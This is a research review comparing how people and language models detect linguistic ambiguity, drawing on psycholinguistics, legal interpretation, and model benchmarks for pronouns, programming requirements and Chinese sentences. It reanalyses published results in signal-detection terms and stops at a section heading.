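Writers also have trouble avoiding ambiguity when they are trying to be clear. In *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)*, Ferreira (2006) asked 40 people to edit sentences such as "The team defeated in the Super Bowl vowed revenge". Readers may first think that the team did the defeating, and adding "that was" before "defeated" prevents the mistake. "The team beaten in the Super Bowl" doesn't have this problem, because "beaten" cannot be the main verb. Ferreira told the participants to include or omit the extra words,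 whichever made the sentence easier to understand. They added the words no more often to the ambiguous sentences than to the clear ones.

In another of Ferreira's experiments, the editors tended to respond to plausibility. They were somewhat more likely to add the words after "the winning team", which sounds like a team that defeated someone, than after "the losing team". Their knowledge of the world may have helped them notice a misreading that they had not noticed from the form of the verb.

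People can also use pauses and stress to make a spoken sentence clear, but often only if they know it is ambiguous. Ferreira describes an experiment by Snedeker and Trueswell in which one person told another to "tap the frog with the flower". Speakers used their voices to show whether the flower was the tool or belonged to the frog, but only when they were aware of both meanings. Allbritton, McKoon and Ratcliff found the same when people read ambiguous sentences aloud.

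Conversation may make speakers more careful. In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, Haywood and colleagues had partners take turns giving and following instructions, and speakers used clearer wording when the scene was confusing. However, Ferreira notes that Kraljic and Brennan found no such adjustment with similar instructions.

Most of these experiments used sentences that become clear by the end, so at worst they usually delay the listener briefly. In *Seeing the moose with binoculars*, Ferrell and Rohde tested ambiguities that could cause lasting misunderstanding. Eighty people heard a short story containing sentences such as "Zainab saw a moose with binoculars" and saw a cartoon that showed who had the binoculars. They then retold the story to someone who had not seen the cartoon. They avoided the ambiguity in 73.9% of 245 cases. The rate was 80.3% for pronouns, 78.8% for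 phrases like "with binoculars" and 61.7% for scope, as in "Every hiker sees a moose". It was 70.6% for ambiguous words, but this result was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

Ferrell and Rohde conclude that speakers anticipate misunderstanding. This is possible, but speakers who had just seen a moose holding binoculars might well say so without noticing that the original sentence was ambiguous. To test whether speakers anticipated the misunderstanding, the experiment would need a condition in which the listener could also see the cartoon. If speakers were less explicit in that condition, they were probably adjusting to what the listener knew.

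### Knowing about an ambiguity but overestimating one's clarity

Speakers may be overconfident even when they know a sentence is ambiguous. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had people read sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun" to a listener while trying to convey one of the two meanings. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the experiment used 40 pairs of people and 16 sentences, 12 with ambiguous structures and four with ambiguous words. Speakers thought their listeners had understood 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the time.

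The Maroon and a university news article, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* (Schonwald), both report that when speakers thought they were understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. This is inconsistent with the other published figures, which fit only if 46% is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought had been understood. Out of every 100 sentences, the results would then be roughly as follows.

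| | Speaker thought the listener understood | Speaker thought the listener misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 |

Speakers therefore caught 54% of the misunderstandings and mistook 12% of the successes for misunderstandings. These hit and false-alarm rates give a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of about 0.5. Speakers could tell to some extent when they had been misunderstood, but were reluctant to conclude that they had been.

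Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to 37 people who knew what each speaker meant. These overhearers thought that the listeners had understood 56% of the time, and they did not systematically overestimate. The speakers' overestimation therefore probably isn't explained just by knowing the intended meaning, which makes other meanings harder to imagine. Keysar suggests that speaking takes effort that leaves less attention for judging the result, and that speakers give themselves credit for every pause and stress they put in. Consistent with the second idea, Schonwlad reports that speakers overestimated themselves more on ambiguous structures than on ambiguous words, which intonation does little to clarify.

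Listeners were not much help in correcting the speakers, because they were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

A later experiment by Lau and colleagues (2022), quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, found larger errors. Chinese listeners thought they had identified the intended meaning of ambiguous phrases 85% of the time, but they had done so only 44% of the time. The speakers guessed that listeners had understood them 70% of the time. American listeners who heard recordings of the Chinese speakers and read the possible meanings in English also overestimated how well they understood.

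Familiarity with a language can make people overestimate their understanding more. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more in Spanish than in Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern. Hearing the language closer to their own made listeners more confident, which accounted for some of the added error. People who share a profession might be overconfident about understanding each other's wording for the same reason, but the experiment didn't test this.

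### What changes when people learn of the ambiguity

*The Effect of Ambiguity Awareness on Second Language Learners' Prosodic Disambiguation* (Zhang and Ding, 2020) tested the same people before and after telling them about an ambiguity. The participants were Chinese university students who had studied English for about 10 years. They heard sentences such as "Put the dog in the basket on the mat", where "in the basket" can describe either where the dog is now or where it should go. Native speakers had recorded each sentence with a pause that made the meaning clear. A pause after "dog" meant the dog should go into the basket, and a pause after "basket" meant the dog was already in it.

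The students first chose between two pictures, and were right 54% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. A week later, they read the sentences with both pictures in front of them and could select one or both. They selected both in only 23.2% of cases. In interviews afterwards, five students said they had realized during the experiment that the sentences could have two meanings, which none had known beforehand.

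Zhang and Ding then explained the ambiguity, without mentioning pauses, and repeated the listening test. Accuracy rose to about 78%, and the students' sensitivity to the difference between the two recorded versions rose from about 0.2 to 1.6. Apparently the students could already hear the pauses but had not known what they were for.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone heard the same sentences again and no comparison group went without the explanation. The students may also have been unusually likely to miss this ambiguity, because Chinese puts such descriptions before the noun, which avoids it. Still, they usually chose one picture even though both meanings were on the screen and they were free to choose both.

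### Ambiguity that only a group reveals

If individuals miss ambiguities this often, asking them to report what they find ambiguous will produce an incomplete list. In 2005, Massimo Poesio and Ron Artstein asked people to mark what expressions referred to in conversations about moving goods by rail. Annotators could mark an expression as ambiguous if they saw more than one possible referent. The researchers called this explicit ambiguity. They called it implicit ambiguity when annotators chose different referents without marking the expression as ambiguous. They found more ambiguity by comparing annotators' answers than by relying on the explicit marks.

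Some of these disagreements are easy to overlook because they make no practical difference. If someone says to attach an engine to a boxcar and "send it" to another city, "it" might be the engine, the boxcar or the whole train. All three will arrive together, so a planner doesn't need to decide which is meant.

Requirements engineers can't easily dismiss disagreements between readers, because a developer may build the wrong thing. Francis Chantree and colleagues applied the idea of nocuous ambiguity to requirements in 2006, starting with phrases joined by "and" or "or", and Yang and colleagues later extended it to pronouns. They surveyed readers and used the split in interpretations to estimate how dangerous each ambiguity was.

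The number of readers limits how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose a share *p* of all readers take one meaning and the rest take another. If *n* readers answer independently, the probability that they all agree is *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. When readers divide evenly, a panel of five will miss the split only 6% of the time. But when one reader in ten takes the rarer meaning, five readers will all agree 59% of the time, and 13 will all agree about 25% of the time. A small panel is therefore useful for finding ambiguities that divide people evenly, but it can't reliably rule out a rare misreading, which may be the one that matters in a safety-critical system.

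### Statutes and contracts

Courts also have to decide whether a text is ambiguous, and the answer can determine who wins. In an English case of 1864, a buyer and seller had agreed on a shipment of cotton from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from India in 1863, one in October and one in December. By the time the second arrived, the price of cotton had fallen, and the buyer refused the delivery. The court accepted the buyer's argument that there was no contract because the two sides had meant different ships.

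Courts usually deal with wording that readers dispute. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, point out that a reader who calls a text ambiguous may mean either that they are unsure what it means or that ordinary readers would disagree about it, however certain each of them is. To see whether the distinction matters, they surveyed nearly 1,000 law students. When students were asked whether a statute was ambiguous, their answers depended strongly on which policy outcome they preferred. This bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree on the statute's meaning.

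The second question seems better for anyone who wants an impartial answer. To answer it well, though, people must predict how others will read the text. They are not very good at this, so even an impartial answer can be wrong.

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, gave people insurance disputes on which real courts had disagreed. One dispute was over whether someone injured by sandblasting equipment had suffered harm from "pollution". Participants gave their own answer and estimated how many others would agree. They divided roughly evenly, but tended to think they were in the majority. Judges made the same mistake, which psychologists call false consensus bias.

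"Pollution" is arguably vague rather than ambiguous in the linguists' sense, since people disagree about where its boundary lies. Contract law treats both as ambiguity if the language has more than one reasonable interpretation. Solan and colleagues suggest that disputes over categories are especially hard to recognize. Most people quickly see both meanings of "Flying planes can be dangerous" once someone points them out. But a person who thinks a lamp is obviously furniture may conclude that anyone who disagrees is mistaken.

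The original study tested only two insurance terms. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) tested 25 with 1,380 people in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*. In one scenario, a policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and strong winds drove waves from a lake into a house. The damage could be attributed to either the wind or the water. In cases like this, which the researchers had expected to be controversial, people overestimated the share of people who agreed with them by an average of 15 percentage points.

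It is reasonable for readers to overestimate somewhat how many people share their reading of a clause. A reader with no other information can treat their own reading as evidence of how others read it. If every split between two readings was equally likely beforehand, the reader should then expect two-thirds of people to agree with them. That estimate is 17 percentage points too high for a clause that divides readers evenly, so researchers who select controversial clauses will find overestimation even among people who reason well.

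People were also poor at telling which clauses were controversial. Their estimates of agreement rose by only about two points for every 10-point increase in actual agreement. Those who answered "can't decide" greatly overestimated how many others would say the same, when most others picked a side. The researchers misjudged some cases too. Some that they had expected to be clear divided participants about as much as the controversial ones.

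In court, this bias can keep a judge from hearing the evidence that would correct it. American courts generally admit outside evidence of what the parties intended if the contract is ambiguous, but not to contradict clear wording. Similarly, they interpret an insurance policy in the customer's favor only if its terms are unclear. A judge who thinks that everyone shares their reading may find the wording clear and so apply neither rule. The parties' disagreement does not prove that the wording is ambiguous, because anyone who stands to gain can claim to have read a contract differently. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges instead treat disagreement among other judges as evidence of ambiguity.

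### Conditions that help or hinder noticing

The experiments vary in quality, and several plausible influences remain untested.

| Condition | Effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a second meaning exists | Helps | Experimental, but Zhang and Ding had no comparison group |
| Context that supports the rarer sense of a word | Helps | Experimental (Hoppe and Kess) |
| Context that supports the common sense of a word | Hinders | Experimental (Hoppe and Kess) |
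| Ambiguity in a word instead of the structure | Unclear | Experiments conflict (Prideaux and Baker; Hoppe and Kess) |
| Two objects of the same kind in view | Helps speakers | Experimental (Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers) |
| Having just used the word in its other sense | Helps speakers | Experimental (Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers) |
| Being the speaker instead of an overhearer | Hinders recognition of misunderstanding | Experimental (Keysar and Henly) |
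| Preferring one legal outcome | Biases judgments of ambiguity | Survey evidence; the bias disappears when the question is about ordinary readers (Farnsworth and colleagues) |
| Comparing several people's independent readings | Reveals ambiguities that individuals miss | Supported by annotation studies and reader surveys |
| More time to look | Probably helps | Suggested by differences between experiments, not tested separately |
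| Training in linguistics | Probably helps | Prideaux and Baker suspected it but did not test it |
| A shared professional background | Probably hinders | Untested; the nearest evidence concerns closely related languages |

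## How well models spot ambiguity when asked

The most direct way to test whether a language model notices ambiguity is to ask it whether a text is ambiguous, or what the text could mean. As with people, the answers are of little use unless the test also includes unambiguous texts.

In an influential early test, Liu, Wu and colleagues asked models to spell out the different readings of ambiguous sentences. They used their AmbiEnt collection of sentence pairs, in which a conclusion follows from one reading of a sentence but not from another. For example, only one reading of "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" implies that any two people there share a language. Human judges considered only 32% of GPT-4's attempts correct, compared with 90% of the readings in the collection. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and in most later tests models judge whether a sentence is ambiguous instead of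 spelling out its readings.

### A test in Chinese

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous sentences and wrote versions of each that have only one meaning. Some sentences contain an ambiguous word, such as *dujuan*, which can mean a cuckoo or an azalea. Others have an ambiguous structure, such as a manager's sentence that can mean either "we need to organize the personnel" or "we need organizing staff". In an example of the third type, which the researchers call semantic-pragmatic, a nurse asks a patient "Can you close the window?", which may be a request or a question about ability. Many linguists would say these words have one meaning and only the speaker's purpose is unclear.

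Wu and colleagues asked eight models that anyone can download whether each sentence was ambiguous. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of one score for ambiguous sentences and one for clear sentences. Each score combines the share of those sentences that a model labels correctly with the share of its uses of that label that are right. DeepSeek-R1 did best with 62.6 out of 100, and the others scored between 36 and 55.

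The paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures together are enough to work out what kinds of mistakes a model made, which a single score doesn't show. The figures are consistent with each other if just under a third of the test sentences were ambiguous, and the following estimates for five of the models assume that proportion.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
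|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.6 | 57% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 63% | 47% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.2 | 18% | 14% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 43.1 | 83% | 75% | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.9 | 88% | 86% | 0.1 | −1.1 |

The largest Qwen3 model scored lower than the smallest, although it was no worse at telling ambiguous sentences from clear ones. Its score was lower because it labeled most sentences ambiguous, while the smallest labeled most of them clear. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often mistake clear sentences for ambiguous ones. This fits the largest Qwen3 model, but DeepSeek-R1 missed 43% of the ambiguous sentences and labeled only 30% of the clear ones ambiguous.

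### What the examples taught

DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 62.6 to 87.0 when Wu and colleagues put labelled examples similar to the test sentence into the prompt. Three fixed examples raised it only to 63.9. Definitions of the types of ambiguity made no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 55.2. A small classifier that they trained on labelled sentences from the collection reached 91.8. They probably tested it on a different mix of sentences, because its accuracy is too high to be consistent with its recall if a third of the sentences were ambiguous.

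The similar examples may have helped DeepSeek-R1 find second meanings. They may also have taught it the annotators' conventions, such as counting polite requests as ambiguous. A model can interpret "Can you close the window?" correctly and still get the label wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with the annotators, not absolute truth.

The gains could also come from quirks of the data. The collection pairs ambiguous sentences with rewritten versions, and removing an ambiguity often makes a sentence longer or more explicit. The classifier received sentence length and grammatical structure as extra inputs, so it could have relied on such differences rather than on meaning. The similar examples might also have included a rewritten version of the test sentence, which would give away the answer. Wu and colleagues don't report taking steps to prevent this.

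Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 listed about 40% of the annotators' readings, less than it would have scored by correctly naming one of two readings every time. Similar examples raised this score by only four points, compared with 24 for yes-or-no verdicts, which suggests that they did not mainly help it find second meanings. But Qwen3 32B improved by 18 points at listing readings and 15 at verdicts, so the examples may have helped some models understand the sentences better. The scoring of the lists may also have been too strict, since no model's list ever exactly matched the annotators'.

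Testing the classifier and the prompted models on sentences from another source would help show whether they understand ambiguity or rely on one collection's conventions and quirks, which might not carry over. Models that understand ambiguity should still recognize it in the new sentences.

### Avoiding a bias towards "yes"

Asking a model which of two sentences is more ambiguous stops it from scoring well by always saying "yes". In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used both this method and yes-or-no questions to test 12 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They built a new collection of 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear sentences and phrases, covering 18 grammatical structures.

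With yes-or-no questions, Gemma 3 4B was right 42.5% of the time, almost exactly what it would have scored by always saying "yes". Qwen2.5 3B was right 58.3% of the time, close to the score for always saying "no". When the models had to choose between two sentences, the best was right only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a d′ of about 0.2, using the formula for a choice between two items, √2 × z(share correct). Several models preferred whichever sentence came first, which puts their scores somewhat below their true ability.

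On an older Chinese collection, the smallest Gemma 3 model picked the ambiguous sentence in only 26% of pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so some difference between the sentences must have led the model to mark the clear ones as more ambiguous.

Mo and colleagues also read the reasoning that Qwen3 32B wrote before answering. Sometimes the reasoning included only one meaning. For one phrase, it gave "the gardener who tends the garden" but not "take care of the garden's gardener". In other cases it identified the wrong ambiguity, for example that people might interpret "scientific evidence" differently. For a phrase that can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", it correctly gave both readings but then labeled the phrase unambiguous because the first reading was more natural.

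That last answer is wrong by the researchers' definition, but it might be right if the question were whether readers would disagree. Farnsworth and colleagues found that law students' answers also depended on which of these questions they were asked. Asking a model only whether a text is "ambiguous" doesn't specify which one it should answer.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a method that doesn't ask the model about ambiguity, but makes small surface changes to a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. With Gemma 3 27B and questions about images, this flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and 46 of 180 clear ones, for a d′ of about 1.2. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the cut-off that best separated the two groups. In 154 of the 164 ambiguous questions the method missed, it was unclear what an expression referred to. The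 model seems to have picked one object and given the same answer each time.

### Ambiguous programming requirements

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested models on instructions for writing short programs. (This is not the Yang group that surveyed readers about pronouns.) Their benchmark, Orchid, starts with 1,304 programming tasks from two existing collections. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested, rewrote each task in four ways, and experts checked all four rewrites of 328 tasks.

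One version of each task contains a word with two meanings, such as "pattern", which can mean an exact piece of text or a formula that matches many texts. Another has an ambiguous structure, as in "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" may be the original list or the sorted one. The third has an ambiguous phrase, such as "remove duplicate occurrences", which could mean deleting every repeated number or keeping one copy of each. The fourth omits a detail, such as the instruction to multiply only the odd digits of a number. Yang, Hu and colleagues call this fourth kind vagueness, and this report calls it underspecification.

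The researchers showed models the original tasks and the rewritten versions and asked whether they were ambiguous. The models found most of the ambiguities, but their precision, the share of flagged tasks that really were ambiguous, stayed near 50%. If a test has equal numbers of clear and ambiguous items, then

precision = H / (H + F)

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Precision of 50% means that F equals H, so d′ is zero. A model that flags 96% of ambiguous tasks at 50% precision also flags 96% of clear ones. It has learned nothing about which are which, and its criterion is about −1.75.

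This calculation depends on the share of test items that are ambiguous. If that share is *p*, a model that flags ambiguous and clear items equally often has a precision of *p*. Orchid has four ambiguous versions of every original, so such a model would have a precision of 80% if all the versions were pooled. But Yang, Hu and colleagues report each type separately, with one ambiguous version per original. The published scores confirm this one-to-one balance. On the 164 tasks from one of the collections, Claude 3.5's scores for all four types imply the same number of false alarms, 154.

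The table shows the share of these 164 tasks that each model called ambiguous. The figures for original tasks follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Original task | Ambiguous word | Ambiguous structure | Ambiguous phrase | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 94% | 97% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 82% | 88% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 79% | 69% | 68% | 85% |
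| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 88% |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 39% | 29% | 30% | 29% |

None of the models detected structural ambiguity much better than chance, with a d′ of at most about 0.25. But their criterion ranged from −1.5 for Claude 3.5 to about 0.6 for CodeLlama, so they differed widely in how readily they reported ambiguity. Four of the five were better at noticing missing details, with a d′ between 0.6 and 0.9.

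Even a correct "yes" often had little to do with the ambiguity in the task. On tasks from the other collection, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the structural ambiguities but identified the ambiguous wording or suggested plausible readings in only 25% of cases.

Some of the false alarms may have been justified. Yang, Hu and colleagues removed worked examples from the original tasks, which could have made some tasks less clear. The experts checked that each rewritten version had at least two plausible readings, but they were not told to check that the original had only one. In the second collection, GPT-4 flagged more of the originals than of the versions with an ambiguous word, which would be odd if all the originals were clear.

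Making the tasks ambiguous also made the models' programs less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote several programs for the same task, 7% of pairs gave different test results for the original tasks, compared with 17% for the ambiguous versions. Comparing several of a model's programs may therefore reveal ambiguities that the model misses when asked.

Although the paper appeared in 2026, these five models date from 2023 and 2024.

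### When the model knows how many to find

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested newer models on 30 business scenarios. They defined four types of ambiguity, put three of them in each scenario, and told the models to name exactly three. The prompt also included definitions and examples.

Only one of these types, which the researchers call linguistic imprecision, is ambiguity in the sense used here. Their example is an order to review "all new and underperforming channels", which could mean channels that are both new and underperforming or channels that are either. Definition imprecision is vagueness, as in a "highly effective" plan. Contextual uncertainty mostly means that needed information is missing. Knowledge inconsistency is a conflict between goals or facts, such as when a company has a rule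 against encouraging dependency but an investor wants maximum daily use.

The models named between 83% and 96% of the types correctly. Every scenario contains three of the four types, so the task amounts to working out which one is missing. Picking three at random would average 75%. The published scores also include how often the models got a whole scenario right and how they handled linguistic ambiguity, which was present in 22 scenarios and absent from eight.

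| Model | Types correct | Scenarios with all three correct | Linguistic ambiguity named when present | Linguistic ambiguity named when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 26 of 30 | 19 of 22 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.2% | 23 of 30 | 18 of 22 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.8% | 19 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 3 of 8 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 83.3% | 15 of 30 | 12 of 22 | 7 of 8 |
| Random choice (average) | 75% | 7.5 of 30 | 16.5 of 22 | 6 of 8 |

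The models found at least 95% of the conflicts and vague terms, and at least 87% of the cases of missing information. Linguistic ambiguity was harder for all of them. DeepSeek 3.2 named it more often when it was absent than when it was present, although eight scenarios are too few to establish a pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, so some models from 2025 could recognize this kind of ambiguity when they were given definitions and told how many types to look for.

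Ozturk Birim and colleagues required exactly three answers so that models could not hedge by reporting every type of ambiguity. This prevents over-reporting, but the study can't measure whether models would over-report without the rule, because the rule fixes how often they say that a type is present. No scenario tests whether they would recognize a clear task. A manager who asks a model to check an instruction doesn't know how many ambiguities it contains, and there may be none.

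Even an upper limit on the number of ambiguities may lead models to report that many. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026), models could report up to three ambiguities each time they read a description of a scientific analysis, and over 60 runs they reported 172 of a possible 180. The description may have contained three or more, but a test with a clear description would show whether the models also report close to three when there are none.

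Tests of programming requirements also suggest that models find some kinds of ambiguity much more easily than others. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o found every ambiguity about numerical precision, but models had more trouble with unclear rules for comparing items or ordering steps. Questions about precision or units usually concern a single number, whereas a reader may need to think through the whole program to see that its steps could go in a different order.

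### How common over-reporting is

Many models over-report ambiguity when asked about it directly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found the same with factual questions, though one model had the opposite bias and missed most of the ambiguous ones.

Models can also report too few problems when asked to check for more than ambiguity. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from five generations to check engineering requirements for quality problems, including ambiguity. The best Anthropic model typically found 47% of the problems that experts had identified, and wrongly reported a problem in 11% of the cases where experts had found none. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means the model tended to under-report problems. Newer models were not consistently better.

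Agents that carry out tasks may also be cautious about flagging ambiguity when nobody has asked them about it. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents asked unnecessary questions in only 2.6% to 17.3% of runs on clear tasks, depending on the model.

Models therefore don't seem to have a general tendency to see language as ambiguous. Asking them directly about ambiguity may prompt them to look for it, much as it would a person. But these studies used different models and materials, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the question. They also all predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

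### What the prompt changes and what depends on the model

To isolate the effect of the prompt, researchers need to change it while keeping the model and the texts the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports such an experiment on a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a text. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. Raising the figure made models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, models gave nearly all the texts the same answer at both figures.

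In 14 comparisons, the models' answers were mixed enough to measure both the criterion and sensitivity well. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, but sensitivity shifted reliably in only three, and its average change was just 0.10. Telling a model that ambiguity is rare would probably also affect how often it reports ambiguity more than how well it recognizes it.

The criterion also depends on the model. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Larger models in the same family were generally better at telling good uses from bad ones. Size did not determine how readily they said "yes", and two versions of one Mistral model, identical in size, had opposite biases. The researchers also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that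 some models were biased toward the word "No" itself. Tests of ambiguity could check for this bias by asking half the time whether a text is clear.

Larger models were generally more sensitive to ambiguity in Wu and colleagues' tests, but Mo and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger or newer models.

A prompt can also improve sensitivity if it provides useful information. To reach a macro-F1 of 87.0 on the same mix of sentences, DeepSeek-R1 would need a d′ of about 2.3. With its original d′ of 0.7, no change of criterion could raise its score that far. Zhang and Ding's students improved similarly after learning how an English sentence could be ambiguous. Their explanation was clearly about meaning, whereas DeepSeek-R1 may have learned only how the annotators used the label.

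Asking a model to flag ambiguity less often is no substitute for such information. Claude 3.5 flagged 94% of the programming tasks with an ambiguous structure and 94% of the originals. If a new prompt cut its false alarms to 20% without helping it tell the two apart, it would also miss 80% of the structural ambiguities.

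## Pronouns, attachment and scope: people and models compared on the same sentences

Most tests of whether models can spot ambiguity compare their answers with experts' labels. A few studies instead give models the kinds of sentences that ordinary readers have interpreted, so they can show whether models find a sentence unclear where people do. The ambiguities in this section are all lasting.

### Pronouns that could refer to either of two people

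Most readers of "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian" take "she" to be Emily, probably because Jessica would already know whom she had seen. But in "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian", "she" could easily be either woman, because Jessica might not know that she had bored him.

*AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) contains more than 96,000 sentences in pairs like this one, which differ only in the verb phrase. Three people rated whom the pronoun referred to in each of 625 sentences, on a five-point scale with the options "definitely" or "probably" the first person, "mostly ambiguous", and "probably" or "definitely" the second. For the clear sentences, between 68% and 92% of answers favored the expected person, depending on the type of sentence. For the ambiguous ones, most answers were "probably" or "mostly ambiguous". Yuan and colleagues also tested five older programs built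 to resolve pronouns, and four gave almost the same answers to both kinds of sentence.

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) gave the human raters' instructions to two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model answered questions about 1,930 AmbiCoref sentences three times. GPT-4o chose the expected person in 80% of its answers to clear sentences, close to people's 77%. Llama did so in only 43%, mainly because it called many clear sentences ambiguous. When the sentences were ambiguous, people's answers moved sharply towards the middle of the scale, while GPT-4o's moved only slightly and Llama's hardly at all.

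GPT-4o matched people overall but differed from them on some kinds of sentences. It did better than people when the pronoun was a subject, as in "she saw Brian" (91% against 80%), but worse when it was an object, as in "the daughter met with her" (65% against 83%). GPT-4o may therefore rely on the pronoun's position more than people do. Both models were also less accurate when the sentence was about women. GPT-4o gave the expected "definitely" answer to 35% of clear sentences about women and 52% of those about men, compared with 49% and 53% for people.

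### Agreement between people and between runs

Shore and colleagues also measured how often all three answers to a sentence were identical.

| | Clear sentences | Ambiguous sentences | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.6% | 9.4% | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 23.6% | 2.1 |

Three people choosing at random among the five answers would all agree 4% of the time, so people's agreement on ambiguous sentences was not far above chance. Shore and colleagues take the smaller drops in the models' agreement as further evidence that models respond less to ambiguity than people do.

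The human figures measure agreement between three people, while the model figures measure agreement between three runs of one model. Suppose half of all readers are certain that "she" is Emily and the other half are certain that she is Jessica. Three readers would all agree only 25% of the time, although each would give the same answer if asked again. Running a model three times is more like asking one person three times, which the study did not do.

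A model can also be consistent because it recognizes the ambiguity. A model that always answered "definitely Emily" to the clear sentence and "mostly ambiguous" to the other would separate them perfectly and still be 100% consistent on both. The better evidence from this experiment is how little the models' answers moved along the scale.

### Resolving clear pronouns and flagging unclear ones

Shore and colleagues then tried shorter prompts. Given only the sentence and the question, Llama resolved 90% of the clear pronouns, so the long human instructions probably caused much of its earlier failure. But it flagged only 4% of the ambiguous ones. Five other prompts offered the models the answer "ambiguous". The table shows some of the results, including two for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

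| | Clear pronouns resolved | Ambiguous pronouns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People, five-point scale | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 88% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 5% | 99.6% |
| Llama, question only | 90% | 4% |
| Llama, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 86% | 6% |
| Llama, told to think step by step | 43% | 75% |
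| o3, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 42% | 73% |
| o3, told to stop and consider the context | 36% | 84% |

No prompt produced high scores on both tasks, a pattern Shore and colleagues call the correct-detect trade-off. A change in how readily a model calls sentences ambiguous would produce the same pattern. The prompt that mentions "the ambiguity here" implies that the sentence is ambiguous, which may be why GPT-4o flagged nearly everything.

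People appear to avoid the trade-off partly because of the scoring. "Probably Emily" counted as correct when the sentence was clear and as flagging the ambiguity when it was ambiguous. The prompts that mentioned ambiguity gave the models no such middle option.

If "probably" counts as a flag for both ambiguous and clear sentences, people flagged 78% of the ambiguous sentences but gave a confident, correct answer to only 51% of the clear ones. Treating all their other answers to clear sentences as false alarms gives a d′ of 0.8. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives between 0.4 and 1.0, depending on the prompt. These are minimum values, because some of the errors were probably confident mistakes rather than false alarms. They can't show whether people or GPT-4o were better at telling clear pronouns from ambiguous ones, and the published scores don't establish that people were.

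Shore and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 62 ambiguous items from Liu and colleagues' AmbiEnt collection. It flagged none of them, although the same prompt had led it to flag 83% of ambiguous pronouns.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and models decide whether "they" is singular, plural or generic. People were about equally good with singular and plural "they", but the best model was worse with the singular. Every singular score in the comparison was below every plural one, yet the p-value was as high as 0.038, which implies that at least one group had very few scores.

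People had the most trouble with generic "they". Many seem to have followed a rule they already knew instead of the study's instructions. Those instructions turned out to be inconsistent, so the author revised the categories. Models tended to follow such instructions despite the inconsistency. This difference could matter when models apply written rules, because human raters who depart from a rule may reveal a problem with it.

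### Which noun a description belongs to

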